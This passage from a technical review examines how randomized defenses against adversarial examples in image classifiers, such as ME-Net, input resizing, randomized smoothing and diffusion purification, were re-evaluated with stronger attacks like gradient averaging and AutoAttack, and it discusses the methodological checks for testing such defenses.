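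The full defense kept 15% accuracy and the base classifier about 10%, so masking and reconstruction at test time seem to add at most a few points against this attack. The comparison is rough, because the base classifier was trained on damaged images but tested on whole ones. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that further work on attacking the full defense was unlikely to lower its accuracy by much. That is a sensible reason to stop, but it doesn't prove that accuracy can't fall much further, and they left open whether a stronger attack could break the defense completely.

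Yang and colleagues had run a related experiment in which the attacker knew the trained network but was unaware of the preprocessing. After 40 steps of PGD, their pure nuclear-norm models still classified 76% to 83% of the images correctly. Preprocessing can therefore disrupt perturbations computed without it, but it gives much less protection when the attacker includes it and averages over the masks.

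### Why adversarial training didn't help more

Tramèr and colleagues report that the same ResNet-18 architecture keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, but 32% with ME-Net added to the training. They thought the attack used during training was the likely cause of the lower accuracy.

Adversarial training protects a network only against the kind of examples it is trained on. ME-Net generated its training examples with seven PGD steps, each using one mask and an approximate gradient from BPDA. If this attack often misses the worst perturbation within the budget, the network learns to resist weak examples but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. Ordinary adversarial training also used seven steps, but with exact gradients.

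This explanation fits ME-Net's accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues reported 85.5% for adversarially trained ME-Net and 79.4% for adversarial training alone, and presented the difference as a benefit of their method. Training on weaker adversarial examples would produce the same pattern, because it reduces clean accuracy less.

Retraining ME-Net with averaged gradients would test this directly. With 40 masks per step, the attack would need 280 gradients per training image instead of seven, and a new reconstruction for each gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did not run this test, so the cause is probable but not established.

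### The AutoAttack evaluation

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test new defenses without tuning for each one. It normally combines four attacks and counts a defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically.

APGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, so 16/255 here, to explore the permitted range. It then shrinks them to refine the result. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint. After each reduction, it returns to the best image found so far. It also carries over part of each move into the next one.

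One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. The other uses a loss that divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so scaling up all the scores does not alone make the gradient vanish.

Cross-entropy has an advantage against random defenses because it keeps pushing down the network's confidence in the right class even after the first mistake. With ME-Net, an image that barely crosses the decision boundary under one mask may be classified correctly under the next. For the same reason, Croce and Hein did not run FAB, another attack in the suite, on randomized models. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so its results lie very close to the boundary.

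ME-Net faced only the two APGD attacks, with 20 gradients averaged at every step. Because the defense is slow, Croce and Hein used 1,000 test images instead of all 10,000. They classified each adversarial image five times. To combine the attacks, they took the version of each image that ME-Net misclassified most often, and they reported average accuracy over repeated runs:

| Model | Clean images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score-ratio loss | Best attack per image | Reported in 2019 |
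|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ME-Net | 87.2% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 40.8% |
| Adversarially trained ME-Net | 84.9% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 52.8% |

The combined figures could be slightly too low if the draws used to choose the best attack for each image also counted toward the score. But the conclusion doesn't depend on combining attacks, because cross-entropy APGD alone reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 30.1%.

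For comparison, Croce and Hein also tested another team's ResNet-18, trained with a fast form of adversarial training. It was 83.3% accurate on clean images and 43.2% accurate under all four attacks in AutoAttack. ME-Net's clean accuracy was less than two points higher, but its robust accuracy was 17 points lower, even though it was tested against only two of the attacks.

These results also show that averaging gradients over masks works much better than random restarts. The 2019 test with 50 restarts used 5,000 gradients per image and left adversarially trained ME-Net with 44.8% accuracy, even under a scoring rule that favored the attacker. Two APGD runs of 100 steps, with 20 masks per step, used 4,000 gradients per image and left it with 26.3%. APGD has other improvements too, so averaging doesn't explain the whole difference.

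### How far the two evaluations agree

Both teams found a large drop in accuracy, but their figures are hard to compare. Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack reduced accuracy to 15% for the pure USVT model and 32% for the adversarially trained one, while Croce and Hein's standard suite reduced it to 18.2% and 26.3%. The hand-built attack was therefore stronger against the pure model, and the standard suite was stronger against the adversarially trained one.

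Croce and Hein did not say which matrix-estimation method their ME-Net models used. They listed the nuclear-norm results as the reported figures, which might suggest nuclear-norm models, but they got their models from the ME-Net team, whose public code page offers only USVT models for download. Their clean accuracy of 84.9% for the adversarially trained model is compatible with both the 85.5% for USVT and the 85.0% for nuclear-norm minimization that Yang and colleagues reported.

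If the models used USVT, neither team attacked the adversarially trained nuclear-norm version. The two teams may also have tested the same networks, in which case the second evaluation confirms the attack but adds no evidence from newly trained models.

Sampling error also matters, since an accuracy of 26% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Croce and Hein's figure of 0.85 points covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same images. Tramèr and colleagues did not report how many images they tested or how they counted a success on a random model. If they used 100 images, the standard error on their 32% would be nearly 5 points. A gap of three to six points between the teams could come from the models, the images, the scoring or the attacks.

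None of these differences is large enough to make the original comparison hold. Adversarially trained ME-Net would need more than about 43% accuracy under attack to match adversarial training alone, and the higher of the two independent results is 32%.

### What "broken" means here

Researchers often call a defense broken when a new attack defeats its main claim, even if some accuracy remains, and ME-Net is broken in this sense. Yang and colleagues claimed that it beat adversarial training by about eight points on CIFAR-10, but under stronger attacks it trailed by roughly ten points or more.

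Pure ME-Net kept between 13% and 18% accuracy, while an undefended network fell to 0% under the 2019 white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues said they wanted to show that the original tests had overestimated robustness, not to reduce accuracy to 0%. They allowed that some of the techniques they studied might still help in a different form.

Neither team attacked ME-Net on MNIST, SVHN or Tiny-ImageNet, which were also part of the original claims. ME-Net's largest reported gain, more than 22 points on SVHN, was measured with the same kind of single-mask attack that led to an overestimate of its robustness on CIFAR-10. The gain is therefore doubtful, but its real size is unknown without a new test.

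Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses before submitting their paper and offered them code or adversarial examples. One team, which the paper does not name, did not reply to the first message, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. The ME-Net team was probably among those who replied, since it supplied models for the study.

The ME-Net team's public descriptions of the method kept the original claim. The abstract of Yang's MIT master's thesis, *On Exploiting Structures for Deep Learning Algorithms with Matrix Estimation* (2020), repeats that ME-Net "consistently outperforms prior techniques" against both black-box and white-box attacks. The thesis dates from May 2020, about three months after the attack paper first appeared online. Yang and colleagues' project page has the same sentence and does not mention the 2020 results.

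## Evidence from other randomized defenses

ME-Net's weakness was typical of defenses that randomize their input. Most of those discussed here also lost much of their reported accuracy under better attacks, though a lack of averaging was not always the flaw in the original tests.

### Warnings and checks

Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed a defense that resizes each image by a random amount and pads it with zeros before classifying it. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked this defense with EOT, using 30 random versions of the image at each step, and fooled the network every time.

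Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines for testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in February 2019, four months before the conference where ME-Net appeared. They told evaluators to average over a defense's random choices, and also to fix those choices and confirm that the attack then succeeds. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the review that suggested averaging for ME-Net, came out that November, about three months before Tramèr and colleagues published their attack.

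The advice for a defense like ME-Net consists of six checks. The first five come from the guidelines, and the sixth follows *Stochastic Security* (2020), which argued that evaluators should judge a randomized defense by its average prediction over many random draws.

1. Average the gradient over more and more random draws. If accuracy keeps falling, the earlier gradients were too noisy.
2. Fix the randomness and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug or a poor gradient.
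3. Double the number of steps and try other step sizes. If accuracy drops, the first search stopped too early or moved badly.
4. Raise the perturbation budget. At half the brightness scale an attacker can turn any picture plain gray, so accuracy above chance means that the attack is missing examples that must exist.
5. Attack the network without its defense. Failure here points to a mistake in the attack code.
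6. Classify the finished adversarial images under many fresh draws. If the results vary widely, a score from one draw is partly luck.

Yang and colleagues left out the averaging. They also tested the adversarially trained version of ME-Net with a longer run of the attack used to train it, which tends to overestimate robustness, according to the guidelines. Carlini and colleagues recommended gradient-free attacks such as SPSA as a further check, but noted that these often fail against randomized models, as they apparently did against ME-Net.

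The number of draws needed depends on the defense. *DRIFT* (2025) tested its own random defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. At a budget of 8/255, increasing the draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 19 points, with 6.3 of those points lost between 10 and 20 draws. Twenty draws, the number AutoAttack uses for random defenses, may therefore still have been too few.

### Learning to tolerate the randomness

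A network classifies masked images badly unless it was trained on them, so ME-Net trains on masked images. In the 2022 paper *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued that this kind of training also removes protection, because an attacker can ignore the randomness if the network gives the same answer under every random choice.

They proved a version of this for a very simple classifier. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve of width 1 centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier goes by the sign. The attacker can move the number by ε. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which shifts the inputs as well as blurring them. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to make up for the shift. Of the inputs that were correct before the attack, the share that stay correct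 is

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)} \ \text{ with no defense,} \qquad \frac{\Phi\big((1-\varepsilon)/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)}{\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)} \ \text{ after retraining.}$$

With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Classifier | Correct before attack | Share of those still correct after attack | Correct after attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
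| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column shows the trade-off that Gao and colleagues proved. Protection shrinks as the classifier learns to tolerate the noise, and disappears once voting cancels the noise. In the last column, which counts all inputs, the defense never does better than no defense, because it looks robust only on the smaller set of inputs it classifies correctly.

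Experiments on photographs gave similar results. The researchers applied up to six random transformations in a row to images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Adding random noise instead of transformations had a similar but weaker effect.

This partly explains ME-Net, whose training on ten masks per image is meant to produce this kind of tolerance. However, Yang and colleagues found that ten masks gave higher white-box accuracy than one, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Their attack used one mask per step, so that result may not hold under a better attack. The simple classifier also has no features to learn, while a real network may learn more robust features from damaged images, as ME-Net's base classifier apparently did.

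Gao and colleagues also questioned whether averaging over random draws had been necessary. Using one draw per step, they attacked five random defenses that earlier teams had broken with EOT, and succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against Xie's resizing defense, they succeeded on every image with 200 gradients per image, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. In most cases they took smaller steps, which let random errors cancel out across steps.

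ME-Net was not one of the five, but the earlier single-pixel example shows how this could work. With one mask per step, cutting the step size from 2/255 to 0.1/255 would move the pixel's average position from 3.8/255 to about 7.7/255, the same as with 40 masks, but would take around 500 steps. A real network's gradient changes during the attack, so small steps might not work as well on ME-Net. Averaging did help when Gao and colleagues used heavy random noise as the defense. With 1,000 gradients per image, attacks using 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each.

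### Attackers who try again

Randomness can also help an attacker, who may eventually get an image misclassified by submitting it often enough, as with ME-Net's unlucky masks. A version of the defense with fixed randomness classifies the same image the same way every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of every test image, grouped the answers into majority votes of various sizes, and compared the results with a version that reused the same noise each time. The random version did worse against repeated tries at every vote size, including the usual 100. The images had no adversarial perturbation, so the simulated attacker only had to keep submitting them.

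Lucas and colleagues then fixed the randomness in three defenses and attacked them with PGD. Two kept nearly all their robustness. The accuracy of the third, DiffPure, fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern but was 88% when it rotated through three. They concluded that the protection came mostly from the deterministic part of each defense. This conclusion is doubtful for DiffPure because later attacks brought both versions far below these figures.

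Their more practical point is that randomness makes a defense harder to evaluate. With a deterministic defense, an evaluator can take a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image and check a grid of points for errors. They did this for k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. The grid search found errors for 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while one run of PGD in the same slices found them for 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap for k-Winners-Take-All shows that the defense made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them. With a random defense, the grid is much harder to interpret because the result at each point can change from one query to the next.

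### Randomness with a proof

Some methods use random copies to prove a bound. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies would go to the winning class, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and length is the square root of the summed squared changes. In practice the defender estimates a lower limit for $p_A$ from a large sample, so the certificate holds with high probability.

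This limit differs in kind from the one in the ME-Net tests. With σ = 0.25 and $p_A$ = 0.9, R is about 0.32, while the largest perturbation allowed in the CIFAR-10 tests has length 1.74. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of only up to about 1.5/255 per value.

Randomized ablation, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, looks more like ME-Net because it deletes random pixels. It protects against an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount. Suppose each copy of an image keeps 75 of 1,024 pixels and the attacker changes six. About 63% of the copies contain none of the changed pixels, so the classifier's predictions for them stay the same. If the classifier labeled at least 90% of the copies correctly before the attack, the attacker can't change the majority vote.

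The same argument gives no bound for ME-Net. At a keep probability of 0.5, a single changed value appears in half of all masks, enough to put any majority in doubt. An attacker with an 8/255 budget can change every value at once, so no mask avoids the perturbation. ME-Net also classifies only one masked copy, and one vote is not enough for such a bound.

Fixing the noise in randomized smoothing invalidates the certificate, because an attacker can then target those particular noisy copies of the input. However, Lucas and colleagues found that their PGD attack did no better against fixed noise than against random noise once the vote included five or more copies.

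### Diffusion purification

The best-known successor to defenses like ME-Net uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The defense adds enough noise to the input to mask a small perturbation, and the model removes the noise before classification. DiffPure, published in 2022, reported 70.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

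The cleaning can take hundreds of steps, and storing them all to compute a gradient takes a lot of memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, an approximation that needs less memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that choice and put DiffPure's accuracy at about 47%. *ADBM* (2024) put it at about 46%.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by saving only the intermediate images and redoing the rest of the calculation on the way back. They averaged over 20 draws per step and classified each finished image 50 times:

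| Defense | Dataset and budget | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Energy-based purification | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |

The ImageNet results come from only 100 images, so they could be off by several percentage points. The energy-based defense comes from *Stochastic Security*, and Hill worked on both papers. For the re-test, the team trained a version with smoother activation functions. That version kept 49.8% accuracy under BPDA with averaging, so the change of network explains little of the drop to 6.1%.

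The attack behind the 54.9% figure already averaged over 20 draws per step, as *Stochastic Security* had recommended, so a lack of averaging was not its weakness. Against DiffPure, Du and colleagues found that BPDA with 20 draws left 86% accuracy, while exact gradients with the same number left 42%. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA's identity approximation is a good match for blurring or JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, which change even clean images a lot. Averaging makes the resulting gradient more stable but does not correct it. Against ME-Net, by contrast, BPDA worked reasonably well once the attacker averaged over masks.

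DiffPure retained some robustness. Its robust accuracy of 42.8% is close to the 43.2% that Croce and Hein measured for a ResNet-18 with fast adversarial training, and its accuracy on clean images was ten points higher than the ResNet-18's. The comparison is loose because DiffPure used a larger classifier, but ME-Net did much worse on the same comparison.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, examined the source of this protection. With the noise fixed, cleaning shrank a cluster of slightly different inputs to about a quarter of its radius, and defenses that shrank it more were more robust. The protection does not come from restoring the original image, since cleaning moved attacked CIFAR-10 images farther from the originals, from an average distance of 1.1 to 3.6.

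Fixing the noise also made the attack much stronger. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 71.9% to 23.7%, while averaging over random noise lowered it only to 59.3%. Liu and Wei regard 23.7% as the true robustness and the rest as gradient masking. That seems too strict for a defense that draws new noise each time, because a real attacker would not know the draw in advance, and the 2019 guidelines let a defender keep it secret. Liu and Wei's averaged attack was also probably not the best available, since Du and colleagues reduced a similar purifier's accuracy to 35.5% without knowing the noise.

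Attackers do even better with several tries. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) counted a defense as failing if any of several cleaned versions of an image fooled the classifier, and accuracy fell below 17.2%. They attributed the earlier high scores to testing only one cleaned version and to faulty gradients. In one example, rounding made the program evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. Classifying many cleaned copies and taking a majority vote restored part of the robustness.

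Researchers still disagree about whether an attack should average over all of a defense's random draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that this can weaken the attack, and they concentrated on the draws that were easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues found that concentrating on those draws made attacks worse and that ordinary attacks did better once the gradients were correct.

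Scoring mistakes can also make a defense look weaker than it is. DiffPure's reported accuracy under an earlier attack, DiffAttack, was 46.9%. When Du and colleagues ran the attack's code and classified the resulting images under 50 fresh draws of the defense's randomness, accuracy was 61.6%. They warned against stopping at the first draw that fools the classifier, because that counts lucky draws as successful attacks.

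Testing has improved unevenly. *NADD* (2026) averages over 20 draws but still uses the adjoint method where exact gradients are impractical to compute. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies purifiers for web pages that AI agents read, uses exact gradients for the diffusion steps and reports several of the checks listed above. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, so the original run had been too short. At a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn any page gray, two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. Unless guessing would be about as accurate, the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

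### Automating the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs tuning to its defense. ME-Net is partly a counterexample, since AutoAttack's standard settings for random defenses lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained ME-Net more than the team's hand-built attack did.

However, AutoAttack depends on the gradients it is given. DiffPure's 70.6% came from running AutoAttack with approximate gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found AutoAttack ineffective against another family of random defenses, partly because it usually aims for a single misclassification, and proposed a stronger attack. An evaluator therefore still has to notice that a defense is random and find a usable gradient.

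Chengyuan Yao and colleagues automated more of this work in 2021. Their program searches combinations of known parts, such as loss functions, attack algorithms and ways around a blocked gradient. It found stronger attacks than AutoAttack on several defenses, but it can only combine parts its designers have supplied.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents, which can read a defense's code and write new attacks, on published defenses and on simpler versions written as exercises. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this paper and the 2020 one. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, and another with a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones. Real research code was evidently much harder for them to attack than clean examples. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents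 can do now, because language models have improved so much since then.
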